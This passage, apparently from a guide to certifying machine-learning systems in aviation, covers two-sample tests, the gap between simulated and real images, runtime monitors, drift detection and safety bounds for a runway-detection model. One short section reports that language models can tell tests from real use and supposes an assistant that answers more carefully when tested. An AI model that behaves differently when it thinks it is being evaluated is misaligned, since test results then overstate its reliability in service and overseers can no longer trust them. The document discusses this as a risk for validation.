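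Nobody has to search through the functions, because a kernel gives the answer directly. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. The common Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. If x and x′ come from one set and y and y′ from the other, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

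The result is large when images resemble others from their own set more than they resemble images from the other set.

Suppose a single brightness score describes each image. Two test images score 0 and 1, two operational images score 2 and 3, and γ is 1. The similarity within each set is e⁻¹ = 0.368, and the average similarity between the sets is 0.101, so MMD² is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101, or about 0.53.

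The size of MMD² depends on the kernel and the data, so no general table of critical values exists. A permutation test derives the critical value from the data instead. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute MMD² for the two sets.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
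3. Compute MMD² again. If the two distributions are equal, this value is as typical as the original one.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 999.
5. Conclude that the distributions differ if the original value is larger than almost all the shuffled ones.

The p-value is the number of shuffles that give at least the original value, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. If 3 of 999 shuffles reach the original value, it is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. In the brightness example there are only three ways to divide the images into two pairs:

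| Division | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1, 2 and 3 (original) | 0.53 |
| 0 and 3, 1 and 2 | −0.02 |
| 0 and 2, 1 and 3 | −0.52 |

The original division gives the largest value, but it would do so one time in three by chance, so four images cannot show a difference at the 5% level. (The estimate can be negative because it leaves out the comparison of each image with itself.)

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the test keeps its false-alarm rate at any sample size if the pooled records are exchangeable. Records are exchangeable if, when the distributions are equal, reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Images from the same flight violate this condition because shuffling them individually separates images that belong together. The applicant should therefore shuffle whole flights or airports, as in the block bootstrap.

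### The classifier two-sample test

The other general method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the sets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the steps. With 2,000 test images and 2,000 operational images, all independent, they would be:

1. Label the test images 0 and the operational images 1.
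2. Shuffle them and split them into 2,000 images for training and 2,000 held out.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out images.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

A classifier that guesses gets 1,000 of the 2,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of √2,000/2, or about 22. A score of 1,060 is 2.7 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.4%.

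When the data come from real flights, the applicant has to keep all images from a flight on the same side of the split, as when separating training and test data. Otherwise the classifier can do better than chance by recognising individual flights, even if the two sets have the same distribution. The applicant should also calculate the p-value from flights rather than images.

With equal numbers from each set, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. An accuracy of 53% therefore suggests a distance of at least 0.06, or at least 0.02 after allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence. The images that the classifier labels most confidently also show where the sets differ. MMD can show this too, because the function that attains the largest difference is high where one set is denser and low where the other is.

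Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the methods on photographs of faces with positive and negative expressions. With 201 held-out images, their neural-network test detected the difference in 99.7% of trials, and the full MMD test detected it in all of them. A faster version of MMD, whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of images, detected it in 58%. The speed matters because full MMD compares every pair of images, or about 20 billion pairs for 200,000 images.

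*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticizes the classifier test for using part of the data for training and for relying on accuracy, which is a coarse statistic. This coarseness is a serious problem when a condition is rare. Suppose 1% of operational images show smoke and no test images do. Even the best possible classifier can only guess on images without smoke, so its accuracy is 50.5%. Distinguishing that from 50% with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 62,000 held-out images.

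The classifier's scores contain more information than its accuracy. Among 1,000 held-out images from each set, about ten would show smoke, all of them operational. If the classifier gives these images its ten highest scores, the probability that the top ten would all be operational by chance is about 0.1% (one half to the tenth power). Before running the test, the applicant should decide how many top-scoring images to count.

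### Why dimension and embedding matter

Both methods can run on raw pixels, but differences are harder to detect when each input consists of many numbers. Reddi and colleagues showed this for MMD by moving one of two bell-shaped distributions a fixed distance along one coordinate while adding more coordinates. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions stayed constant, so the problem stayed equally hard in principle. But the test's power fell as the dimension grew, for every bandwidth they tried.

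The reason is that MMD depends on distances between inputs. If every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two inputs in d dimensions averages 2d. Moving one distribution by 1 along one coordinate adds 1 to the average squared distance between inputs from different sets. But the standard deviation of the squared distance grows from about 2.8 in one dimension to 55 in 384 dimensions and about 2,500 for the 786,432 numbers in a runway image.

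Reddi and colleagues trace the belief that MMD works well in high dimensions partly to earlier experiments that shifted every coordinate at once, which made the distributions easier to separate as the dimension grew. The error in estimating MMD does not grow with dimension, as they point out, but this does not help if MMD itself shrinks towards zero.

Engineers therefore usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. It can concentrate relevant differences in fewer dimensions, but neither test can detect a difference that the embedding discards. For example, if the embedding contains only each image's average brightness, a plain grey image can have the same embedding as one that is half black and half white. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes for malware data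 that two-sample tests can give different results depending on the representation.

The kernel can also discard information. Gretton and colleagues mention a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. A Gaussian kernel can in principle separate any two distributions of embeddings. Some deep two-sample tests, including the one in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), compare only the average embedding of each set, so they depend even more on what the network has learned.

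The runway model's own internal features are a natural embedding. If all the information that reaches the output passes through one layer, and the features in that layer have the same distribution in both sets, then the outputs do too. But the failure rate may still differ. A straight road that the model mistakes for a runway can produce the same features as a real runway, so the comparison shows no difference although the output is wrong. The applicant should therefore also use an embedding from a network trained for a different purpose, and specify both embeddings in the test plan.

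### When the tests find no difference

As with tests of single parameters, failing to find a difference does not show that two data sets match. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) therefore builds equivalence tests on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The tolerance for these tests is hard to choose because a small MMD does not limit how much the failure rate can change. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is at most twice the total variation distance, but the total variation distance can be large even when MMD is small.

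The classifier test has the same limitation, since its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance, and a better classifier might raise that limit. Neither result can replace the distance in the earlier bound on the failure rate in use. To obtain that bound, the applicant needs either limits on the shares and failure rates in each bin, or labelled images from operation.

Comparing two parts of the same data set helps to interpret a measured distance. *MID* (2026) does this for medical scans paired with organ outlines. A held-out set of 123 CT scans had a distance of 0.011 from a reference set of 1,105 CT scans from the same source, which shows how large the distance is when nothing important has changed. MRI scans of the same organs had a distance of 0.278 from the reference set, about 25 times as much. The applicant can calculate such a baseline for runway images by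 randomly splitting the flights into two halves and comparing the images from each.

### Simulated and real images

Simulators can produce exactly labelled images of conditions that are dangerous or expensive to photograph. The applicant needs to know whether the model fails as often, and in the same situations, on these images as on real ones. A two-sample test would only confirm that the two sets of images differ, since a classifier would probably distinguish rendered runways from real ones easily.

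*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the renderer can matter even when the parameters match. The researchers generated about 110,000 runway images with five tools: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. They gave all five the same list of aircraft positions, orientations and times, and used different airports for the training and test data. They then trained 11 runway detectors that differed only in the sources of their training images.

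The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four tools. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps, which both drape satellite photographs over terrain, did reasonably well on each other's images. The detector trained on all five sources did best on average. A comparison of distances and angles would have found almost no difference between these sources.

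Cleaning can also change the distribution of a data set. The plan in this one was for about 30,000 images per tool, but only 18,000 to 26,000 passed quality control. A typical reason for rejection was a camera position inside the surrounding terrain, so airports near hills probably lost more images than others. An applicant should check representativeness again after cleaning.

Every test image in that experiment was synthetic. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real photographs from Airbus. They trained the detectors on 1,000 real daytime images, on 10,000 X-Plane images (half at night), or on both. The test sets contained 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from eight airports that were not in the training data. The scores are average precision, which reflects both missed runways and false detections, on a scale from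 0 to 100.

| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that aligns their features | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Training with simulated night images almost tripled the score on real ones, although no detector was trained on real night images of runways. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did about as well by day as the one trained on real photographs, but Chigot and colleagues' simulated set covered 199 airports, compared with 19 in the real set. This daytime result contrasts with the poor transfer from X-Plane to other generators, although the two studies used different detectors, data and scores. Similarity between simulators is evidently a poor guide to how well simulated images can replace real ones. The differences between the last two rows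 are too small to rank the methods, given only eight airports.

These results support the use of simulated images for training. For testing, the applicant has to show that failures on simulated images predict failures on real ones, and the best evidence comes from matched pairs of real and simulated images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) runs three fixed models on the driving data set KITTI and on its synthetic copy, Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces the path of the real camera frame by frame. One model predicts the steering angle, one finds the drivable area and one finds lane lines.

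Suppose an applicant has 1,000 such pairs of runway images, and the model fails on 30 real images and 30 simulated ones, so both failure rates are 3%. If it fails on both images in only five pairs, 25 of the 30 real failures have no simulated counterpart. The equal rates may then be a coincidence that would not hold in other conditions. The applicant should therefore report the paired results as well as the two rates. If the simulator is not deterministic, the applicant should also run each pair several times, because *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that varying outcomes make the gap harder to measure.

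A model may also produce the same output for different reasons. *C-DFF* (2026) checks whether a driving model relies on the same parts of the scene, such as roads or vehicles, in the real and the synthetic image. On the KITTI pairs, it showed that the models differed and that the objects they relied on shifted. The method depends on another network to label the scene and on an estimate of which pixels were decisive, and its robustness to these two choices has not been tested. It seems more useful for finding faults in a simulator than for setting a pass mark.

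Simulation platforms typically provide no real images to pair with their synthetic ones, according to *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025). For the runway system, the applicant could create pairs by recreating a sample of recorded approaches in the simulator. This would provide evidence for the conditions in those recordings, but not for conditions that nobody has photographed.

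### Models that can tell a test from use

A model that can distinguish test inputs from operational ones may behave differently on the two. Researchers have found that several current language models distinguish test prompts from real ones well above chance, an ability called evaluation awareness, and that some behave differently when their reasoning mentions that they are probably being tested. Suppose the maintenance assistant from the earlier example answers more carefully when a question looks like part of a test. Its failure rate would then be higher in use than in the test, even if the test questions matched real ones in language, length and topic. Such a match does not justify applying the test result to operation, because the failure rate within each bin differs between the two. Testing with real questions from the logs, presented exactly as in service, reduces the problem. Comparing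 parameters cannot rule it out, because the model may respond to a cue that nobody recorded.

### Monitoring individual inputs

After approval, the system itself can check each input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds of monitor and builds one of each for runway detection:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the approved conditions hold. The study's version compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, with fixed ranges.
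- An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the image resembles the training images. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in training.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is failing. It compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections.

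The ODD monitor is the easiest to certify, because engineers can verify its rules by conventional means. But it can check only what the aircraft measures. The researchers had no weather data for their images, so their monitor did not check weather. To test the other two monitors, they added fog, blur, noise and other faults to 2,212 images without changing the recorded positions, so by design the ODD monitor could not detect these faults. It also cannot detect the "novelty" data that Kaakai and colleagues describe, for which the ODD lacks a parameter.

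Running an ODD monitor on the development data is a useful check in itself. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the first version of the LARD data set lay inside the study's ODD. The researchers removed the rest before training.

Where experts cannot write the rules, a monitor could use the region that Christensen and colleagues derive from recorded states. They avoided neural detectors because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

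A more basic limitation of out-of-distribution detectors is that unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of failure, since a model may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The study therefore scores monitors by their effect on safety, using the shares of images on which a monitor stops a wrong output, lets one through, or rejects a correct one.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) monitor the internal features of a runway model. They say EASA's guidance requires this in addition to monitoring inputs and outputs. They trained the model on images from LARD 2.0 and decomposed its features into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns that behaved alike across four image sources as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style, such as haze or colour. The model's final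 layer relied almost entirely on content. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, most of them content, to judge whether the model has found enough of the runway.

On an artificial data set, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen bad input has a 96% chance of receiving a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. The result is promising, but all four image sources were simulators or satellite imagery, so a pattern that counts as content may behave differently in real photographs.

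### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 can give mostly false alarms. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is bad, meaning that it takes the runway model into conditions it cannot handle. Suppose also that the monitor gives each approach one score, and that the scores of good and bad approaches follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.96 then means that the two averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The table shows the results for 100,000 approaches, of which 100 are bad.

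| False-alarm rate | Bad approaches caught | Bad approaches missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 73 | 100 | 21% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 19 of every 20 alarms are false, and the monitor still misses 44 of the 100 bad approaches. Even if it caught all 100, it would give ten false alarms for each correct one at that rate. Pilots may start to ignore alarms that are mostly false. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more failures, which have to be counted towards the overall failure rate in the safety argument.

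False alarms are harder to avoid when a monitor checks every image. Suppose each of the four image properties in the runway study has a cut-off that rejects 1% of ordinary images. If the properties are independent, the monitor rejects 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of ordinary images. Flying from 6 kilometres to 500 metres at 60 metres per second takes about 92 seconds, and the camera records about 2,750 images in that time. Even if all of them were ordinary, more than 100 would trigger an alarm on average.

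The system could wait for several alarms in a row before warning the pilot. This removes isolated errors, such as those caused by a flash of reflected light. It does little to prevent false alarms caused by an unusual but harmless landscape, because these persist from image to image. It also delays correct warnings.

### Detecting drift across a fleet

Each input may look normal even though the mix of inputs has changed, for example because a new customer flies mostly at dusk. To detect this, the operator has to compare batches of recent data with the test set. The logs must include the images that the monitors rejected, because leaving them out would make the operational data look more like the test set than it is.

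*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for such comparisons in medicine and lists MMD and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as candidate methods. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. A monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the months are independent.

A sequential test lets the operator check the data after every flight. Suppose 5% of approaches should have reduced visibility, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. The test starts with a score of 1. After an approach in reduced visibility, the operator multiplies the score by 10/5 = 2, and after any other approach by 90/95 = 0.947. If the true share is 5% and the approaches are independent, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the share is 10% from the start, the score reaches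 20 after about 145 approaches on average.

This test has two drawbacks. If the share rises only to 7%, the score tends to fall slowly, so the test may never detect the change. If the change comes late, the test takes longer to detect it because the score must first recover from a low value. After 1,000 normal approaches, the score is typically so low that detecting a rise to 10% takes about 950 more approaches.

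A variant called CUSUM solves the second problem by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below that, but the repeated resets remove the lifetime limit on false alarms. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, an average of at least 1,000 normal approaches pass before a false alarm, and detecting a rise to 10% takes roughly 330 approaches. The operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but detection then takes longer.

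### Harmless and harmful shifts

The size of a shift is a poor measure of its effect on safety. In the earlier table, the runway model fails on 1% of images with good visibility and a high sun, and on 20% of those with reduced visibility and a low sun. Suppose the share of images with good visibility and a high sun rises from 75% to 85%, and the share with good visibility and a low sun falls by 10 percentage points. The total variation distance is 0.10, and an ideal classifier test would detect the shift with about 600 held-out images. Yet the overall failure rate falls only from 1.55% to 1.45%.

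Now suppose the share of the hardest combination rises from 1% to 2% and the share of the easiest falls by one percentage point. The distance is only 0.01, so the same test would need about 62,000 images to detect the change, but the failure rate rises to 1.74%. An operator who monitors only one overall distance would be alerted to the improvement and would probably miss the deterioration. The operator should therefore also track the shares of the conditions in which the model is weakest.

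Some changes affect only the correct labels, not the inputs. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, the same scan may require a different label. Comparing images cannot reveal this change.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method meant to raise an alarm only for shifts that make a model worse. The researchers tested it on heart disease records from different hospitals and on tissue images that varied with each hospital's staining and equipment, using samples of 10, 20 or 50 cases. Such methods could greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but they must assume some connection between the model's behaviour and its errors, since unlabelled inputs do not show which outputs are wrong. In an application for certification, they would be better suited to deciding when to collect labels than to replacing labels. *Keeping Medical AI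 Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects drift and experts then label cases periodically.

An alarm about a single input needs a response within seconds. The runway system should withhold its output, tell the pilot and record the images. For a shift across the fleet, the operator has time to investigate, and the plan should set out the steps in advance:

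1. Rule out faults in the data, such as a dirty lens, a software update that changed the colours, or a wrong unit.
2. Find where the difference lies, for example by inspecting the images that a classifier most confidently labels as operational.
3. Label a random sample of recent images and calculate a new bound on the failure rate.
4. If the model still meets its limit, update the target distribution and record the reasons.
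5. If it does not, or if the sample is too small to tell, restrict the ODD or suspend the function at the affected airports until the applicant has more evidence.

If the applicant retrains the model, the new version needs an independent test set that follows the updated distribution.

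## Joining proofs and statistics in one safety argument

A proof about a learned model usually has a condition attached: if A holds, the output is acceptable. A might be that the input lies in a certain region, or that a measurement is accurate to within 5 metres. The system can then fail only when A is false, so

P(failure) ≤ P(A is false)

The proof cannot establish how often A is false, but tests on representative data can put an upper bound on it. Applicants can combine the two kinds of evidence in several ways, depending on which part of the system they can verify.

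### A proven controller behind estimated perception

The network that finds runways is too large to verify, but the controller that acts on its output can be small. Suppose an autopilot uses the runway system to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Once a second, it removes a fifth of the sideways offset that the camera system reports. If y is the true offset, e the error in the reported one and w the distance the wind moves the aircraft in that second, the next offset is

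y − 0.2(y + e) + w = 0.8y − 0.2e + w

If y is at most 10 metres, e at most 5 and w at most 1 in either direction, the next offset is at most 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 metres. An aircraft that starts inside the corridor therefore stays there as long as the limits on e and w hold. If the controller were a small network, a verifier would have to check the same step for all permitted offsets and errors.

The applicant then has to show that the camera system's error rarely exceeds 5 metres. An approach takes about 92 seconds, so the controller uses about 92 estimates. If each had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, up to 9.2% of approaches could include an estimate that does. Counting whole approaches is therefore better. If 3,000 independent approaches contain no excessive error, the rate is below 0.1% per approach at 95% confidence.

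The argument also assumes that the equation describes the aircraft's motion and that the wind stays within its limit. Less obviously, it assumes that the test approaches resemble those the autopilot will fly. Skilled pilots may rarely stray more than 3 metres from the centreline, and the network may be less accurate at 9 metres. The applicant needs test approaches flown by the autopilot, or at least images from the whole corridor.

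### Local proofs weighted by use

For a model with a few numerical inputs, engineers can divide the input space into cells and try to prove the model correct throughout each one. The overall failure rate F is the average of the cells' failure rates, weighted by their shares of use, and a proof sets a cell's rate to zero. Suppose a verifier proves the cells that make up 97% of use, finds counterexamples in cells that make up 0.1%, and runs out of time on the remaining 2.9%. The applicant counts every input in the refuted cells as a failure and tests 300 random inputs from the undecided ones. If none fails, the failure rate there is at most 1%, and

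F ≤ 0.1% + 2.9% × 1% ≈ 0.13%

Testing alone would need about 2,300 failure-free inputs to support the same limit. This reduction depends on knowing the weights, which software testers call the operational profile. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* mentions an existing scheme called RELAI that samples test inputs according to such a profile.

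This calculation is useless for images, because the boxes a verifier can handle contain almost none of the images the camera will take. The applicant can instead draw images at random from operation and try to prove, for each one, that the output stays correct under any noise up to a stated limit. In the earlier example, a verifier proved robustness for about 93% of the images in set B. If the outputs on those images were also correct, about 72 of the 1,000 images remain unproved, and we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 8.7% of operational images could fail under some permitted noise.

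The bound is much higher than the model's ordinary failure rate of 1.55%, partly because every timeout counts as a failure. In return, the applicant does not need to know how the noise is distributed. The images must still be representative, independent and correctly labeled.

### The ForMuLA study

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace used proofs and statistical data checks side by side in a joint study from April 2023, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA). As EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains, the model estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists the properties that the study examined:

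- **Stability:** small disturbances around a data point do not cause large changes in the output.
- **Robustness:** the model behaves acceptably on inputs near the boundary of the ODD.
- **Monotonicity:** the output moves in the required direction. For example, the estimated life should not rise if a wear indicator climbs faster during the period examined.

Proving such properties over the whole input space takes a lot of computation. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the global properties of a remaining-life network with local ones at the points of its test set. They wrote these as linear constraints and checked them both by computing bounds on the output and by searching for counterexamples through simulation. They left calculating how much is lost by replacing the global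 properties to future work.

If the local property holds at 1,000 points drawn independently from operation, we can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 0.3% of operational points. But successive readings from one bearing resemble each other, so if the 1,000 points came from 20 bearings, it would be cautious to count them as only 20 observations. That raises the limit to 14%.

EASA names the scalability of verification tools as a challenge and calls for more research on models with many inputs. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) provides a remaining-life network and its properties as a test for verification tools, and the winner of the 2026 competition solved every problem in that category. Computation is therefore no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size. However, some of the winner's answers were counterexamples, which show that the network violates a required property,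 and a faster tool would not change that.

To check representativeness, the study compared the durations of individual flight regimes, such as cruise, with normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. The main test was chi-squared. The study also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests, and the Lilliefors test, a version of Kolmogorov-Smirnov for a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from the data. Stefani and colleagues recount several problems that the study's authors reported:

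- A test could reject data that looked like a good match.
- Changing the significance level changed the verdict, but the new level needed its own justification.
- The data set was small, and some bins had few or no expected values, which made the test less reliable.

An equivalence test would address the first problem by allowing a stated tolerance, but it would need more data than the study had.

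To check completeness, the study proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and confirming that each contains enough examples. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, the study's demonstration covered only the combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and the researchers judged the result by eye. They did not specify how small the subspaces should be.

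The study also suggested Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into n slices and chooses n points so that every slice contains exactly one. With two parameters and ten slices each, the ten points are spread across every slice, but the sample is still incomplete because it covers only 10 of the 100 combinations.

### Estimating how often a property fails

When a verifier runs out of time, the applicant can check the property on random inputs instead. The number of violations gives an upper bound on how often the property fails, just as the number of failures gives one for the failure rate. This works for networks of any size because it requires only their outputs.

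The result of random testing depends heavily on how the inputs are drawn. Suppose the predicted runway corners must stay within five pixels of their marked positions when each of the image's 786,432 values changes by up to 1/255. If the applicant draws every change independently and uniformly, the changes almost cancel out across the image. The requirement also covers brightening the whole image by 1/255, but an average change that large is about 1,500 standard deviations from the mean of the random draws. No practical number of samples would include a change close to it. Sampling realistic effects, such as changes in exposure, blur and haze, would be more informative.

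An estimated probability of failure under random noise is also weak evidence that a model withstands deliberate attacks. Suppose harmful noise exists for 1% of images, but only one noise pattern in 1,000 causes a failure on those images. Random noise then causes a failure on 0.001% of images, while an attacker who can find a harmful pattern succeeds on 1%. The applicant has to state which of these two probabilities the safety argument needs.

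### Safety nets

A safety net combines a network with a lookup table that contains the correct output for every input on which the network is wrong. In a paper from August 2026, Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. Existing tables give the correct advisory at every point of a grid, so the researchers could check the networks exhaustively:

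1. Train the networks on all the grid points, without a separate test set.
2. Run them on every grid point and compare their advisories with the original tables.
3. Store every point where the two disagree, along with the correct advisory.
4. In operation, round the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point. Use the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise run the network.

The combined system agrees with the original tables at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a larger lookup table. The failure rate is therefore zero under any distribution over those points, so this guarantee does not depend on representative data.

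The last row gives the size of a plain table that stores a one-byte advisory at each grid point. The other figures come from the paper or follow directly from it.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
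| Training time on a workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Plain table of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Speed is not a problem, because the system needs one advisory per second and a workstation's processor computes one in less than 50 microseconds on average. The saving in memory is more doubtful. The researchers compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X logic requires, but HCAS and VCAS cover a much smaller range of situations. Since the system rounds every state to a grid point, the plain table would give the same advisories in less space and with no network to certify.

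More compact storage could change this. The researchers estimate that it would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. Safety nets may also be worthwhile for the full systems, though the researchers warn that one for ACAS Xu would be considerably larger than theirs. A comparable grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. The size of the resulting safety net is unknown.

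The guarantee does not cover the states between grid points. HCAS has grid values at 40 and 60 seconds to closest approach and none between them, so the system treats an encounter with 49 seconds left as if it had 40. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points, which can lead to a different advisory. To measure this effect, the applicant could draw random encounters from the expected distribution and compare the two advisories. This would give a statistical bound on how often they differ between grid points, where the exhaustive check does not apply.

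The paper describes an earlier study by Damour and colleagues that avoided these gaps. They divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network could give a wrong advisory anywhere in each box. Boxes without a proof went into the lookup table. The guarantee covered continuous regions, but only for encounters with zero time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

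Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check satisfies EASA's objectives for generalisation bounds and for verification against requirements. Their argument is convincing for the grid, but EASA's objectives apply to the whole ODD, which is continuous. The applicant should also repeat the check on the aircraft's computer, which may round differently from the workstation. The workstation would need less than half an hour to check all the VCAS points, but an exhaustive check is not possible for a camera system.

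### Monitors and backup systems

When engineers cannot store the correct outputs, they can add a monitor that checks for signs of trouble and a simpler system that takes over. Cofer describes a flight demonstration of this arrangement for collision avoidance. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a path. Separate software predicted the movements of both aircraft, assessed the two paths and selected one. The demonstration also included a deliberately defective network.

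Verification can show which failures the monitor needs to catch. For a neural collision avoidance algorithm from Boeing, a verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

Engineers may be able to prove that the monitor switches to the backup early enough to avoid a collision. The proof assumes that the intruder's measured position is correct and that the prediction allows for every manoeuvre the intruder can make. Engineers have to use sensor data and flight records to estimate the probability that either assumption fails.

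If the monitor relies on statistics, the calculation should use its miss rate on the model's own failures. Suppose a model fails on 1% of approaches, and the monitor misses 2% of the faults that engineers inserted into test images. Multiplying the two gives an undetected failure rate of 0.02%. But if the monitor misses 30% of the model's real failures, because the same haze causes errors in both, the rate is 0.3%. Measuring the relevant miss rate is difficult when the model rarely fails. If the monitor catches all of 30 observed failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 9.5%.

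A monitor does not necessarily make approval easier. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA does not allow a learned component's assurance level to be lowered merely because the component is part of a larger system, and that EASA will initially accept no learned components at the two highest levels, A and B.

### A combined bound for the runway system

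Suppose the runway system has an ODD monitor that withholds the guidance when an approach leaves the approved conditions. A failure means that wrong guidance reaches the pilot at least once during an approach. The applicant can divide the possible failures into three cases:

- The aircraft leaves the ODD and the monitor misses it. At most 1% of approaches leave the ODD, and the monitor misses at most 2% of these, so this case contributes 1% × 2% = 0.02%.
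- The aircraft stays inside the ODD but meets a combination of conditions that the test did not include. At most 0.3% of approaches do so, and the applicant counts all of them as failures.
- The conditions were part of the test, but the model fails. This happens on at most 0.1% of approaches.

The total is 0.02% + 0.3% + 0.1% = 0.42%, or about one approach in 240. The contributions can be added even if the cases are related, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

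Untested conditions account for more than two thirds of the bound. Even if unlimited testing in the conditions already covered reduced the 0.1% to zero, the bound would still be 0.32%. The applicant would do better to test the untested conditions or exclude them from the ODD. Exclusion would raise the share of approaches outside the ODD to 1.3%, which contributes 1.3% × 2% = 0.026%, and the bound would fall to about 0.13%. But the pilot would lose the guidance on another 0.3% of approaches, and the monitor would have to recognise the excluded conditions as reliably as the others.

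An applicant might also propose a less pessimistic failure rate for untested conditions, such as the model's 20% in the hardest tested combination. That would reduce the total to 0.18%, but it would assume, without evidence, that the untested conditions are no harder than that combination.

The separate term for untested conditions is necessary only because the applicant chose which conditions to test. If the test approaches were a random sample of future operation, their results would also cover rare conditions, and the term would be unnecessary. Such a sample is hard to obtain before a system enters service, so most applicants will need the term.

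### Dividing the confidence

The bound contains four estimated quantities. For all four estimates to hold at once with 95% confidence, their risks of error must add up to at most 5%, as in the Bonferroni correction. If the applicant divides this risk equally, each estimate needs 98.75% confidence, and the invented results below are sufficient.

| Quantity | Independent evidence | Result | Upper bound |
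|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches that leave the ODD | 2,000 recorded approaches | 10 left | 1% |
| Departures that the monitor misses | 217 deliberate departures | None missed | 2% |
| Approaches in untested conditions | 3,250 other recorded approaches | 3 in untested conditions | 0.3% |
| Failures in tested conditions | 4,380 test approaches | No failures | 0.1% |

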